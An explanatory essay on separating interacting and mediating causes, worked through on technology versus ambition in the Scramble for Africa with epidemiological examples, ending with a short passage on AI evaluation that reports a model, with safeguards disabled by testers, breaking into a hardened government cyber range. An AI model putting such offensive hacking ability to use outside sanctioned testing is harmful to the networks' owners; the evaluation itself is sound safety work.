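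Some interactions remain on every scale that keeps the outcomes in the same order. If a cause raises the outcome in one setting and lowers it in another, no such scale will make its effects equal. VanderWeele and Knol give the example of a trial of two breast cancer treatments, in which patients under 50 with low levels of progesterone receptor did better on the treatment without tamoxifen and all other patients did better on the one with it. Lewontin's crossing lines for different genotypes are interactions of this kind. So is the case where both causes are needed and neither does anything alone, since three of its four outcomes are equal on any such scale and the fourth differs. Lewontin's premise is safest in these cases, and historians who think that technology and ambition were each necessary for the conquest are describing such a case.

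### How epidemiologists count cases

Epidemiologists routinely study interacting causes, and they have largely given up expecting the shares to add to 100 percent. In an example from Pearce and Greenland (2022), the number of people per 1,000 who get lung cancer over ten years is 1 with neither exposure, 5 with asbestos alone, 10 with smoking alone, and 35 with both.

If the people with both exposures had never smoked, they would have had 5 cases instead of 35. Smoking's attributable fraction, the proportion of cases that would not have occurred without it, is therefore 30 out of 35, or 86 percent. Without asbestos they would have had 10 cases, so asbestos's attributable fraction is 25 out of 35, or 71 percent. (Pearce and Greenland print 61 percent, which looks like an error.) The two fractions add up to 157 percent.

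The excess comes from the 21 of the 35 cases that needed both asbestos and smoking, because those cases count toward both fractions. Of the rest, 9 needed only smoking, 4 needed only asbestos, and 1 would have happened anyway. This sorting assumes that neither exposure ever prevents cancer or interferes with the other.

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman pictured each case of a disease as a pie whose slices are the causes that together produced it. Removing any slice would have prevented the case, so the case counts towards the fraction of cases attributed to each cause, and these fractions can add up to more than 100 percent.

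Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, emphasise that the strength of a cause depends on the prevalence of the causes it acts with. We can apply this to lung cancer. Smoking adds 9 cases per 1,000 among people not exposed to asbestos and 30 among people who are. If a proportion q of the population has been exposed, and exposure is unrelated to smoking, smoking adds 9 + 21q cases per 1,000 on average. That is about 10 cases if 5 percent of people have been exposed and 19.5 if half have.

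The figure of 19.5 is also smoking's Shapley value in this example. With two causes, the Shapley value of one is its average effect in a population where half the people are exposed to the other. So 19.5 describes that population, not the people who had both exposures, among whom smoking added 30.

The same formula shows how much of one cause's effect depends on another. When half the population is exposed to asbestos, removing the asbestos would prevent 10.5 of the 19.5 cases due to smoking, or 54 percent, even if people kept smoking. VanderWeele and Knol note that such figures are useful when we can't act on a cause directly and want to know what else to change.

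People in the 1880s who couldn't make European governments less ambitious might have asked how much harm those ambitions would do without the new weapons and medicine. In the Scramble table, the new motive adds 40 units with the new capability and 20 without it, so half of that 40 depends on the capability. We can work this out without dividing the joint units between the two causes.

Epidemiologists sometimes give interaction its own share, as the threefold rule does. VanderWeele and Knol give the example of a 2004 study of breast cancer, alcohol and a variant of the XRCC3 gene. Compared with non-drinkers without the variant, the odds of the disease were 1.12 times as high for drinkers without it, 1.21 times as high for non-drinkers with it, and 2.09 times as high for drinkers with it. The combined increase is 1.09. Alcohol alone accounts for 0.12, the variant alone for 0.21, and the interaction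 for the remaining 0.76, or 70 percent. Under an older measure, the interaction's share is 0.76 divided by the whole 2.09, or 36 percent. In the Scramble table, the interaction's share can similarly be given as 40 percent of the rise or 33 percent of all the territory.

Even a table that shows no interaction can mislead us about individual cases. Pearce and Greenland imagine two people. One gets the disease from either exposure, and the other gets it only from both together. Each exposure alone makes one person ill, and both exposures together make both people ill, so the effects add exactly. We would see the same figures if one person were vulnerable only to the first exposure and the other only to the second.

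The same example works with two kingdoms instead of two people. Suppose that new capability alone would bring down one of two kingdoms, that the new motive alone would also bring down one, and that together they bring down both. A historian who concluded from these totals that the causes don't interact, and credited each with one conquest, could be wrong. One kingdom might have fallen to either change and the other only to both together, in which case neither conquest can be credited to just one cause.

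## What do these tests say about technology and motive in the Scramble?

Historians can observe only one cell of the invented table, so they have to estimate the others from earlier decades, other places and the few conquests that failed. These estimates are rough, but some are good enough to show which cause made more difference once we choose a comparison.

### Did technology supply any of the territory?

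By Sober's test, the conquest of Africa can't be divided into a share due to technology and a share due to ambition, because the two did not contribute land in a common unit. Steamboats carried soldiers upriver, quinine kept some of them alive there, and ministers sent them because they feared rivals. King Leopold's Congo covered more than 2 million square kilometres, and nobody could mark on a map which part came from his steamers and which from his greed.

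We can't measure the shares of ambition and guns by crediting treaty land to ambition and land taken in battle to guns, because both causes could contribute to either kind of acquisition. Governments claimed much of Africa by treaty before their armies arrived, but many of the rulers who signed knew what European guns could do, and Europeans could not have enforced some of the treaties without guns. Taking land in battle also depended on ambition, since the officers who fought needed a government that wanted the land.

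We can assign shares to causes of death because they mostly exclude one another. For example, we can count the soldiers who died of malaria and those who died in battle. Before the twentieth century, disease killed more soldiers than the enemy did in almost every campaign, according to *Disease and Empire by Philip D. Curtin (Book Review)*, a statistician's blog post about a historian's study of European armies in Africa. But even a complete count of these deaths wouldn't show how much territory the armies gained because of quinine, since that depends on what they would have done without it.

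### Why the 1880s and not the 1840s?

Europeans traded on the African coast for centuries before they occupied the interior, and historians usually explain the delay by disease. *Statistical Reports on the Sickness, Mortality, and Invaliding among the Troops*, an 1840 review of British army records from the 1820s and 1830s, gives an annual death rate of 483 per 1,000 soldiers in Sierra Leone. Some of those deaths took place in the Gambia, where the death rate was higher, and correcting for them lowers the figure to 350. Of 108 men who landed in the Gambia in late May 1825, 87 were dead by 21 September. The reviewer doubted that any government could justify keeping Sierra Leone "at such a price".

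By the late nineteenth century, 70 or 80 of every 1,000 white people in coastal cities such as Lagos and Freetown died each year, according to *Colonialism, malaria, and the decolonization of global health*. Those who went inland fared much worse. The coastal rate is less than a quarter of the corrected rate for Sierra Leone, but the two aren't strictly comparable because the coastal rate covers white residents in general.

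Quinine contributed to the Scramble. LibreTexts' *Motives and Means of Imperialism* explains that the British discovered in the 1840s that people who took it before exposure could avoid malaria, and that Dutch plantations in Indonesia had increased the supply by the 1870s. The evidence from the time looks very strong. A medical journal's *Monthly Summary* reported that in 1856 only seven of the 1,680 men in Britain's African squadron, who took quinine daily, died of fever. Among 526 soldiers in Sierra Leone who did not take it, 161 died.

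This comparison breaks Northcott's rule that the background must be the same on both sides, because the squadron's men lived on ships while the soldiers lived on shore. The naval doctor Alexander Bryson had shown in 1847 that sailors who stayed on deck ran almost no risk of malaria. So the figures combine the effects of quinine and sleeping offshore, and we can't tell from them how much each contributed.

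Curtin's findings cast more doubt on the medical explanation. In *Disease and empire*, he reports that the death rate from disease among European soldiers fell by nearly 90 percent between about 1815 and 1914, but mainly in barracks. Soldiers on campaign, especially in the tropics, kept dying at rates as high as ever. When France invaded Madagascar in 1895, disease killed its troops at a rate of 300 per 1,000, not far below the rate in Sierra Leone seventy years earlier. The rate among troops stationed there fell to 30 after the conquest and to 5 by 1913.

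The historian William Cohen, in *Malaria and French Imperialism* (1983), found much the same throughout the French empire. The French used surprisingly little quinine into the twentieth century, and in the conquest of the Western Sudan their own men died at a rate of 280 per 1,000. The empire grew anyway, because officers recruited Africans in the territories they had conquered and sent them to conquer new ones. Curtin's figures show why this worked. In Sierra Leone between 1816 and 1837, fevers killed 41 percent of British soldiers each year but only 0.2 percent of African troops. The French conquest did not require quinine, because French commanders could use African soldiers instead.

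Steamboats could reach the interior long before the Scramble. In 1841 Britain sent three up the Niger to promote trade and Christianity and to undermine the slave trade. Of the 145 Europeans on board, 130 caught fever, and the senior medical officer, McWilliam, recorded in his *Medical History of the Expedition to the Niger* (1843) how the disease abruptly ended the expedition. In 1854 William Baikie took another steamer up the river, gave his men quinine and lost none of them to disease. Later boats had iron hulls, propellers and steel boilers that were less likely to burst, and African porters could carry them in pieces around waterfalls.

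Firearms changed most. The muzzle-loaders of the 1840s were not much better than the muskets many African armies had, but the breech-loaders of the 1870s were. Hiram Maxim built his machine gun, which fired eleven bullets a second, in 1884. It can't explain why the Scramble began, but it may help to explain why later campaigns were so one-sided. Curtin calls the new weapons "the technological stars" of the 1880s and 1890s because they brought easy victories over people who didn't have them.

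Motives had changed as well. Two of the seven conquering states did not exist in the 1840s, because Italy was unified in 1861 and Germany in 1871. Industrial demand for palm oil, rubber and cotton had grown. According to LibreTexts, governments that had secured a territory often tried to conquer its neighbours to keep rivals away. As late as 1865, a parliamentary committee had advised Britain to withdraw from most of West Africa because of disease. In 1882 Britain occupied Egypt, and France, which had shared control of the Egyptian government's finances, resented this. By then there was what Curtin calls a "frenzied international competition for empire".

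To rank the two causes, we have to ask what Europeans would have done with the means of the 1840s and the ambitions of the 1880s, and then the reverse. Nobody can run either experiment, but we have some useful evidence about both. In the 1840s, Europeans who tried to enter tropical Africa usually failed. Headrick counts many such attempts in *Imperialism and Technology*. The Niger expedition, for example, clearly had the motive but lacked the means. The French did conquer Algeria at this time, but slowly and at great expense. This evidence suggests that the change in capability since the 1840s made a larger difference to who ruled the tropical interior than the change in motive did. Guns contributed more to this than medicine did.

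If we use the 1870s as a later baseline, the ranking changes and motive makes the larger difference. In 1868 a British army marched to Magdala in Ethiopia to punish the emperor Tewodros II, defeated him and left. In 1874 another British army, under orders to take quinine and drink boiled water, marched on Kumasi, the capital of the Asante empire in what is now Ghana. It burned the city and left. Both armies could win in the interior, but their government didn't want to stay there. By 1896 British troops were back in Kumasi, this time to bring Asante under British control. Their weapons had improved, but the army of 1874 had already been good enough to take the city.

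There are only a few cases here, and governments probably wanted less in the 1840s partly because they expected to fail. Still, the cases explain how two careful historians can study the same period and rank the causes in opposite orders. One compares the Scramble with a time when Europeans tried and failed, and the other with a time when they succeeded and went home.

### Why did one power take a territory and not another?

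The European powers had broadly the same means. All of them could buy or make breech-loaders, steamboats and quinine, and recruit African soldiers, so these explain little of why some gained more than others.

The differences that did exist don't match the results very well. According to Curtin, French troops in Africa almost always died of disease at higher rates than British troops, yet France acquired one of the two largest empires on the continent. Belgium was small and had almost no colonial army when its king, Leopold, acquired the Congo, which was more than seventy times its size. He succeeded largely because the stronger powers preferred him to one another, and their rivalry helped him more than his weapons did.

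Egypt is the clearest case. Britain and France both had money at stake there and both had warships off Alexandria in 1882. French deputies refused to pay for an expedition, and Britain went in alone. Britain rather than France occupied Egypt mainly because the British government was more willing. France's capability made almost no difference because France chose not to use it.

Capability mattered more when European powers confronted each other. In 1898 a French expedition of fewer than 200 men reached Fashoda on the upper Nile and claimed the area. A much larger British force arrived by river soon afterwards, and France, whose navy was also weaker, withdrew rather than fight. But such confrontations were rare, since the powers settled most of their claims by treaty. To explain why a territory became French rather than British, a historian should usually begin with the governments' aims and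 the bargains they made.

### Why did Ethiopia escape?

Italy wanted Ethiopia enough to invade it, so a lack of European ambition can't explain why Ethiopia stayed independent when nearly all its neighbours were colonised.

The dispute began with the Treaty of Wuchale, which Italy and Ethiopia signed in 1889. The Italian text obliged the emperor Menelik II to conduct his foreign affairs through Italy, while the Amharic text only allowed him to. When Menelik rejected the Italian reading, Italy tried to enforce it. On 1 March 1896 an Italian force of between 14,500 and 17,800 men attacked his army near Adwa. Estimates of the Ethiopian force range from 73,000 to more than 100,000. About 6,000 men on the Italian side died and nearly 4,000 were captured.

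Most of Menelik's soldiers carried modern rifles, imported largely from France and Russia, and he had more than 40 pieces of artillery. The Italians had 56 artillery pieces but few other advantages. To save money, their commander, Oreste Baratieri, had kept his men on old rifles to use up old cartridges. Ethiopia therefore faced a much smaller gap in weapons than other African states did.

Rifles alone were not enough. Samori Ture had modernised his army too, and the French captured him. At Coatit in January 1895, about 3,900 troops under Italian command, nearly all of them Eritreans, beat an Ethiopian force of 19,000, of whom 12,000 had rifles. The Italian side was outnumbered by almost five to one, about the same as at Adwa. Adwa differed partly in the Ethiopian artillery and partly in the Italians' own conduct. Many of the Italian soldiers were new conscripts, they had poor maps, and their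 columns lost touch with each other in rough country and met the enemy separately. The government in Rome had pressed Baratieri to attack, and his army was about to run out of food. Headrick's reviewer in Connections describes Ethiopia as a case in which "over-confident aggressors" forfeited their technological advantage.

Capability, mainly that of the Ethiopians, is the main explanation for why Italy lost at Adwa when other European armies won. But the defeat alone doesn't explain why Ethiopia remained independent for the next forty years, because a lost battle didn't have to end the war. The Boers, who also had modern rifles, defeated the British several times in 1899, and Britain responded by sending more than half a million men against armies that never exceeded 50,000. Italy recognised Ethiopian independence instead, and the Italian government fell. Britain was much richer than Italy,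 so the difference was partly one of means, but the British government also cared more about southern Africa than Italian voters cared about Ethiopia.

When Italy invaded again in 1935, it had both the will and far better equipment. At Amba Aradam in February 1936, 70,000 Italian troops with 280 field guns, 5,000 machine guns and 170 aircraft defeated 80,000 Ethiopians with 18 field guns and 400 machine guns. The comparison between 1896 and 1936 again supports capability as the explanation, though the Italian dictatorship was also committed to the war in a way the government of 1896 never was.

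### What were the historians explaining?

Some historians of the Scramble give conflicting answers to the same question. Others compare the conquest with different alternatives, so they are answering different questions, though they often write as if they disagreed.

Headrick explains why Europeans in the late nineteenth century could conquer, and so cheaply, places where earlier Europeans had failed. He compares newer tools with older ones while holding ambitions the same. This comparison doesn't explain why Europeans wanted these places, and he lists their motives without ranking them.

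J. A. Hobson, a British journalist who had reported from South Africa, explained in *Imperialism* (1902) why Britain sought territory overseas. He argued that British workers earned too little to buy what British industry could produce. The rich therefore had savings that they couldn't invest profitably at home, and financiers pushed the government to secure places to invest abroad. Hobson's alternative was a Britain with the same means of conquest but a fairer distribution of income, where home demand would have absorbed the savings and eased the pressure for empire.

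Ronald Robinson and John Gallagher, in *Africa and the Victorians* (1961), asked why British ministers who had long been content with influence began to claim tropical Africa in the 1880s. They thought the ministers mainly wanted to protect the routes to India, through the Suez Canal and around the Cape. A nationalist revolt in Egypt seemed to threaten the canal, so Britain occupied the country. France retaliated by challenging British influence elsewhere in Africa, and Britain later claimed land in East Africa to guard the sources of the Nile. Their explanation compares these events with what would have happened in Africa without the Egyptian crisis.

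David Fieldhouse, in *Economics and Empire* (1973), looked at crises on the edges of European influence, where traders, missionaries and officials quarrelled with African rulers or other Europeans. Governments annexed territory to deal with these crises, which explains why they took a given place at a given time instead of leaving it to the traders. In *British Imperialism* (1993), Peter Cain and Antony Hopkins focused on London instead. They argued that landowners and City financiers, who mixed socially with ministers and shared their outlook, shaped British policy to suit finance and trade. They were comparing the real Britain with one whose government was closer to manufacturers, or to no particular group.

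Headrick's account and Robinson and Gallagher's can both be right. A minister may send an army because he fears for the Suez Canal, and the army may win because it has breech-loaders. Fieldhouse also fits well with Robinson and Gallagher, since the revolt in Egypt was the kind of local crisis he had in mind. Fieldhouse and Hobson are further apart, but surplus savings might explain a general pressure to expand while local crises explain where governments gave way to it.

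The conflict between Headrick and Cohen is real. Headrick claims that medicine opened Africa to Europeans, and Cohen, who cites him among the writers he is arguing against, denies this for the same armies and the same alternative. Cohen and Curtin seem to have the better evidence on this point, at least for French campaigns. But Headrick's case also rests on steamboats and firearms, and Curtin himself emphasises the new weapons, so technology could still have been necessary even if quinine was not.

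Robinson and Gallagher also disagree with Cain and Hopkins about why Britain occupied Egypt. Robinson and Gallagher thought the threat to the canal was decisive. Hopkins argued that the canal was in no serious danger and that ministers wanted to protect British investments and trade. Each side claims that Britain would have occupied Egypt without the other's motive. When the Ottoman government stopped paying many of its foreign debts in 1875, Britain did not occupy Constantinople. This suggests that unpaid debts alone were not usually enough to cause an occupation, but the comparison is limited because an attack on the Ottoman capital would have risked a much larger war. Perhaps ministers needed both motives, in which case removing either would have prevented the occupation, and neither side can show that its motive mattered more.

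Historians also dispute how much the Egyptian crisis contributed to the Scramble as a whole. Leopold had sent Stanley to the Congo in 1879 and France was already pushing into the Western Sudan, so some kind of partition was under way before 1882. Without the crisis, Europeans might well have divided Africa anyway, perhaps later and along different borders. Robinson and Gallagher explain the actions of British ministers more convincingly than they explain Africa's loss of independence.

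Hobson's theory has a similar difficulty. Fieldhouse and others pointed out that most British investment abroad went to places such as the United States, Australia and Argentina, and very little to tropical Africa. If surplus savings had been the main reason for taking land, we would expect governments to have taken land where the savings went. South Africa, with its gold mines, fits the theory much better than Nigeria or Uganda does.

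### What can statistics add?

Historians rarely put numbers on these differences, but some economists have tried to explain which countries became colonies and when. *Determinants and Economic Consequences of Colonization* (Ertan, Putterman and Fiszbein, 2012) covers 111 countries outside Europe. Western Europeans colonised 92 of them between 1463 and 1937 and never colonised the other 19.

The tests use three kinds of explanation: early development, geography and disease. They measure early development by how long agriculture and organised states had existed in a country, and by which technologies, such as writing, ploughs, firearms and steel, its people used in 1500. They measure geography by latitude and by the distance from Europe by sea and land, and disease by an index of how favourable local conditions are to malaria. One model predicts whether Europeans colonised a country, and another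 predicts the year for those they did colonise.

Countries with more early development were less likely to become colonies and, if they did, became colonies later. Malaria had no clear effect on whether Europeans colonised a country, but was strongly associated with being colonised later. This fits the historical evidence quite well, since disease seems to have delayed Europeans in Africa without stopping them.

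The authors report that early development alone explains a little under a quarter of the variance in timing, geography and disease alone explain 34.2 percent, and together they explain 46.5 percent. The separate figures add up to more than the joint one because the causes overlap, since countries with long histories of farming and statehood are not scattered at random across the map. Early development accounts for nearly 25 of the 46.5 points if we enter it first but only 12.3 if we enter it last, so the order matters even though the model contains no interaction.

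As Lewontin argued, the share of variance a cause explains depends on the population studied. When Ertan and colleagues excluded the Americas and Oceania, leaving the 62 colonised countries of Africa and Asia, the share of variance in the timing of colonisation explained by early development fell from nearly a quarter to 6.8 percent. Each of their three measures of early development still had a statistically significant effect. The Americas presumably matter so much because Europeans colonised them early and many of their peoples had none of the technologies that delayed conquest in Asia.

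Their results for whether a country became a colony also depend on the sample. They reran the models without Lebanon, Syria, Israel, Jordan and Iraq, which had long belonged to the Ottoman Empire, and without the former Soviet countries, which Russia had ruled. The figures below are pseudo R² values, which measure how much better a model fits than one with no explanatory variables.

| Countries included | All causes | Early development alone | Early development as a percentage of all causes |
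|---|---|---|---|
| All 111 | 0.564 | 0.247 | 44% |
| Without the five former Ottoman countries | 0.635 | 0.451 | 71% |
| Without those five or the former Soviet countries | 0.561 | 0.353 | 63% |

Removing five countries nearly doubles the figure for early development. Those five are exceptions to the general pattern because they were among the world's oldest farming societies but still became colonies after the Ottoman Empire collapsed. Dropping Iraq from the list doesn't change how early development works in Nigeria or Japan. The direction of the effect is much more stable than its size, and the authors rightly put more weight on it. The published version of the study, *Who Was Colonized and When?* (2015), reports that the effects of distance, disease and latitude depend more on the choice of countries than the effect of early development does.

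These tests don't show how much Headrick's technologies mattered. The study measures the technology that the people Europeans tried to conquer had in 1500. It leaves out European rifles, steamboats and quinine, whose effect could hardly appear in a comparison between countries, because at any given date Europeans could use much the same technologies in all of them. It also leaves out European motives, unless latitude stands in for some of them, since Europeans may have wanted land where they could live comfortably or grow particular crops.

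*Land productivity and colonization* comes closer to testing motive. It covers 136 present-day countries between 1462 and 1922 and finds robust support for the idea that naturally productive land encouraged colonisation. Productive land would have been worth more to a conqueror, but it could also have fed his army, so this variable mixes motive with capability.

We also learn little from these studies about why Africa in particular lost its independence. Ertan and colleagues count every African country in their data except Liberia as colonised, including Ethiopia, which Italy occupied for five years. Because the outcome barely varies, comparing African countries can't show what caused it. Researchers could follow the same regions year by year to see whether Europeans advanced sooner where steamers could go or where malaria was milder. Even then, they would struggle to separate the effects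 of the new weapons from those of the new rivalry, because both reached nearly all of Africa within the same twenty years.

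## What if capability creates motive, or motive creates capability?

In the invented table of the Scramble, capability and motive vary independently, but in the actual Scramble each may have affected the other. Better weapons can make a government want land it had never thought of taking, and a government that wants land can pay for better weapons.

When one cause produces another, the second depends causally on the first. This differs from interaction, which means that the effect of one cause depends on the level of the other. A match and oxygen interact to start a fire, but striking the match doesn't produce the oxygen. One cause can also depend on another without interacting with it. Suppose new capability always adds 10 units of territory, a new motive always adds 20, and the new capability always produces the new motive. The two effects simply add, but new capability raises territory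 by 30 units, 10 directly and 20 through the motive.

### Did the means create the wish?

Headrick claims in *Imperialism and Technology* that "a technological advantage is itself a motive for imperialism". He thinks people are tempted to use any new power over nature, and that those with an advantage over others are tempted to bully them with it. He cites the historian Michael Adas, who argued that Westerners took their technology as proof that their religion, culture and even biology were superior. Industry also gave Western countries a huge demand for raw materials and the means to seize them.

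Some of this may not be a change of motive. A government that takes more land because conquest has become easier hasn't necessarily grown more ambitious, just as someone who buys more bread when the price falls hasn't necessarily grown hungrier. But Adas's argument does describe a change of motive, because people who had come to think themselves superior would probably have kept thinking so without their guns.

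The African cases give the claim mixed support. British armies won at Magdala and Kumasi and then went home, and France stayed out of Egypt in 1882, so a technological advantage didn't always create a wish to conquer, at least not quickly. But the parliamentary committee that advised Britain in 1865 to leave most of West Africa did so because of disease, which suggests that the expectation of failure had limited ambition.

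There is also evidence that motive produced capability. Headrick calls the revolution in firearms a by-product of industrialisation and of wars and rivalries among Europeans and Americans. But those rivalries were mostly about power in Europe and America, so the wish to conquer Africa probably contributed little to the development of the breech-loader.

The dum-dum bullet is a clearer case of motive creating capability. The British arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, developed it in the 1890s after officers complained that the bullets from their new rifles passed through charging men without stopping them. It tore large wounds, and according to *Imperialism and War Technology*, Europeans used it only against Africans and Asians. Headrick's account of aviation is similar. By the early twentieth century, colonised peoples were acquiring modern weapons, and aircraft offered a way to restore the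 advantage that the imperial powers were losing on the ground. The wish to hold colonies helps explain why governments sent aircraft there, though nobody invented the aeroplane for that purpose.

Some medical work had the same origin. The British government fitted the steamers of the 1841 Niger expedition with a ventilation system to purify the air, because doctors blamed fever on bad air. Most of the Europeans on board caught fever anyway. In 1898 Alfred Jones, a Liverpool shipowner who traded with West Africa, founded a school of tropical medicine. By then the conquest of Africa was nearly over, so the school could help Europeans stay there but can't explain how they conquered it.

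Headrick suggests a third possibility, that competition within Western society drove both technology and imperialism. If so, capability and motive would have risen together even if neither influenced the other.

### Three ways to hold motive fixed

Suppose that in the invented table new capability always produces the new motive, and that the motive would not have changed without it. Changing capability then takes a region from 10 units of territory to 60, so capability's total effect is the whole rise of 50 units. If something had held motive at its old level, the new capability would have taken the region only from 10 to 20, an effect of 10 units.

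"Hold motive fixed and change technology" could therefore mean several things. If nobody interferes with motive, technology's effect is 50. If motive stays at its old level, the effect is 10. If motive is at its new level throughout, the effect is 30, because territory rises from 30 to 60. Comparisons of AI systems would be ambiguous in the same way if greater capability made the systems behave worse.

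Northcott requires the background to be the same with and without the cause, but he admits in a footnote that changing a cause generally changes the background too. He sets this aside as a technicality. That is harmless in most of his examples, but here the change in background makes the difference between 10 units and 50.

It is also hard to picture what would have kept motive at its old level. A treaty against annexation might have, but it might also have reduced spending on weapons, which would have changed capability too. If temptation simply comes with having an advantage, we have to imagine governments that had the Maxim gun and felt no temptation to use it. This isn't impossible, since the British governments that brought their armies home from Magdala and Kumasi came fairly close.

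Statisticians have names for some of these comparisons. Motive here is a mediator, a cause that lies between another cause and the outcome. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* distinguishes two kinds of direct effect. For a controlled direct effect, we set the mediator to the same level in every case. For a natural direct effect, we set it in each case to the level it would have had there if the first cause were absent, or if it were present. A historian using the first would imagine every European government equally reluctant to annex. One using the second might imagine each government as eager as it would have been without the new weapons, and Leopold might still have wanted the Congo.

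### VanderWeele's four parts

The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele showed how to split the total effect of a cause into four parts when that cause both produces a second cause and interacts with it. We can apply his method to capability, using the old motive as the reference level. The interaction in the table is 60 − 20 − 30 + 10 = 20 units.

| Part of capability's effect | Calculation (invented figures) | Units |
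|---|---|---|
| Direct effect, with motive at its old level | 20 − 10 | 10 |
| Reference interaction, with motive that would have been new anyway | 20 × 0 | 0 |
| Mediated interaction, with motive that capability made new | 20 × 1 | 20 |
| Effect through motive alone | 30 − 10 | 20 |
| Total | 60 − 10 | 50 |

The reference interaction is zero because, without the new capability, motive would have stayed at its old level. If some regions would have faced the new motive anyway, the parts change.

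| Regions that would have faced the new motive anyway | Direct | Reference interaction | Mediated interaction | Through motive alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Half | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| All | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

The more rivalry or greed would have grown without the new weapons, the less of the conquest we can trace to the weapons. In the last row, capability's total effect is 30 units, the same difference it made on Northcott's measure when motive was already in place.

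If Europeans had lost their new weapons after becoming more ambitious, only one of the two parts that pass through motive would have remained. They would have taken 30 units, 20 more than at the start, and those 20 are the effect through motive alone. The other part, the mediated interaction, would have disappeared because it depended on both the raised ambition and the weapons that raised it. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, note that analysts often treat this part as a nuisance, but use three hypothetical cases to argue that it can matter to doctors.

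An older method multiplies the effect of the first cause on the mediator by the effect of the mediator on the outcome. *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects* points out that this kind of method assumes the two causes don't interact. When they do, it can give the wrong answer. In the Scramble table, the new motive adds 20 units with the old capability and 40 with the new one, so there is no single effect of motive to multiply by.

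VanderWeele's four parts add up to the whole, but they don't divide the conquest between capability and motive. All four are parts of capability's effect, and three of them also involve motive. The whole rise counts as the effect of whichever cause comes first. If we reverse the direction, so that the new motive always produces the new capability, motive has a total effect of 50 units, of which 20 are direct, 20 are mediated interaction and 10 come through capability alone.

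The parts also depend on the reference level, which *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* calls an arbitrary choice. With the new motive as the reference, the direct effect of capability is 30 units and the reference interaction is minus 20, while the other two parts stay at 20 each. The total is still 50, but VanderWeele cautions that percentages generally make sense only when all the parts have the same sign.

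We can calculate all this because we invented all four cells. To estimate the average parts from real cases, VanderWeele's method needs four assumptions. The first three are that no unmeasured factor affects both capability and territory, both motive and territory, or both capability and motive. Competition between states, which Headrick thinks drove both technology and imperialism, would violate the third unless historians could measure it.

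The fourth assumption is that capability doesn't affect any common cause of motive and territory. Trade may well have been such a cause. Steamboats increased trade on African rivers, and that trade gave governments a reason to annex the land and started local quarrels that drew in troops. This assumption is also the most disputed, because it concerns the new capability combined with the motive that would have existed without it, and nobody can observe that combination.

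Historians who want only the total effect of 50 and the direct effect of 10 don't need the last two assumptions. The difference of 40 is the amount of territory that Europeans would not have taken if motive had been held at its old level.

### When one cause always brings the other

If new capability always brings the new motive, only two of the table's four cells occur. Some regions face the old capability and the old motive and lose 10 units, and others face both new ones and lose 60. Capability then accounts for all the variance in territory lost, and so does motive. A historian who studied a thousand such regions still couldn't discover that the direct effect of capability is 10, and would need exceptions, such as armies that could have stayed but didn't.

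Lewontin's example of discrimination in hiring raises a similar problem. Genes for skin colour lower people's income only because of how employers behave, yet an analysis of variance counts the low income as heritable. Lewontin regards the employers' behaviour as part of the environment, but that behaviour depends on the genes. People can also sort themselves into environments without any discrimination. For example, Lewontin mentions that individuals sensitive to heat may seek out cooler places.

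The report that income is heritable is true as a statement about the total effect, because the same person would have earned more with different genes for skin colour. But the figure would mislead anyone who took it to mean that only a change in the genes could help, since a law that stopped employers from discriminating would remove the effect without changing the genes.

Capability's total effect in the Scramble table can mislead readers in the same way. The new weapons increased the territory taken by 50 units, but 40 of those units depended on a change of motive, which a government could have resisted. A reader who sees just the total might conclude that only disarmament could have prevented the increase.

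### Are earlier causes more important?

Historians often call the earlier causes of an event underlying and the later ones proximate, and many give the underlying causes priority. A. H. M. Jones, a historian of Rome, argued that barbarian invasions were the primary cause of Rome's fall because internal decay, the main alternative explanation, was partly a result of the invasions. Someone could similarly argue that technology was the primary cause of the Scramble because it created the ambition.

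Northcott rejects this inference. In another version of his example about the CIA and bin Laden, he supposes that the funding and the terrorist cell Mohammed Atta later formed in Germany each raised the probability of a major attack on the United States early in this century from 0.1 to 0.7. Each cause then has a strength of 0.6, even if the funding helped cause the cell, so an earlier cause need not be stronger than a later one it helped produce.

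These figures are consistent only if the funding made such a cell certain to form. If it had given the cell an even chance of forming, the funding alone would have raised the probability of an attack to 0.4, giving it a strength of 0.3. The later cause would then be twice as strong as the earlier one, which supports Northcott's case.

The Scramble table works the same way, provided that motive never changes without the new capability. Northcott measures a cause against the background at the time it occurred. If the new capability was certain to produce the new motive, capability has a strength of 50 units and motive 40. If it gave motive only an even chance of changing, its arrival raised the expected territory from 10 units to 40, halfway between 20 and 60, so capability's strength is 30. Motive's strength is still 40, because territory rose from 20 to 60 when motive did change. Capability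 is stronger than motive only if it made the change of motive more than 75 percent likely.

Northcott also applies his argument to the dispute about whether economic change or ideology drives history. Suppose that a middle class grows richer, comes to believe more strongly in political rights as a result, and that this belief leads to democratic reform. Wealth and belief are both causes of the reform and may be equally strong, but their strength can differ over a particular period. In the short run, a change in ideology would affect the prospects for reform quickly, while a change in wealth would take time to alter people's beliefs, so ideology explains more. In the long run, a change in ideology without any change in wealth would fade, so economics explains more.

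He concludes that the general dispute between the two theories has no substance. That goes a little too far, because his long-run answer assumes that ideology depends on economics and not the reverse, which is one of the points in dispute. People who think ideas can last without economic support would expect a different result, and could look for evidence in societies where beliefs changed but wealth did not.

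If European ambition in Africa depended on technology in the same way, a reluctant minister could have delayed a conquest but not prevented it for long. This fits what happened after 1865, when Britain annexed territory in West Africa within twenty years despite the committee's advice. But by then France and Germany were also claiming land, and fear of losing trade to them could have changed British minds even if British weapons and medicine had not improved.

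## Can capability and misalignment be measured separately in AI systems?

People who test AI systems can run one system hundreds of times, change its instructions and count what it does. Historians can't rerun the Scramble for Africa with better guns and the same ambitions, so testers should be able to separate capability from misalignment much better than historians can separate weapons from motives. To some extent they can, but a system's capability and conduct each affect its results on tests meant to measure the other.

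To measure capability, evaluators test whether a system can do difficult tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests hacking skills on simulated networks called cyber ranges. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a well-defended range in which AISI had planted no attack route. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, broke into it in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so the test showed what they could do rather than what they would ordinarily agree to do.

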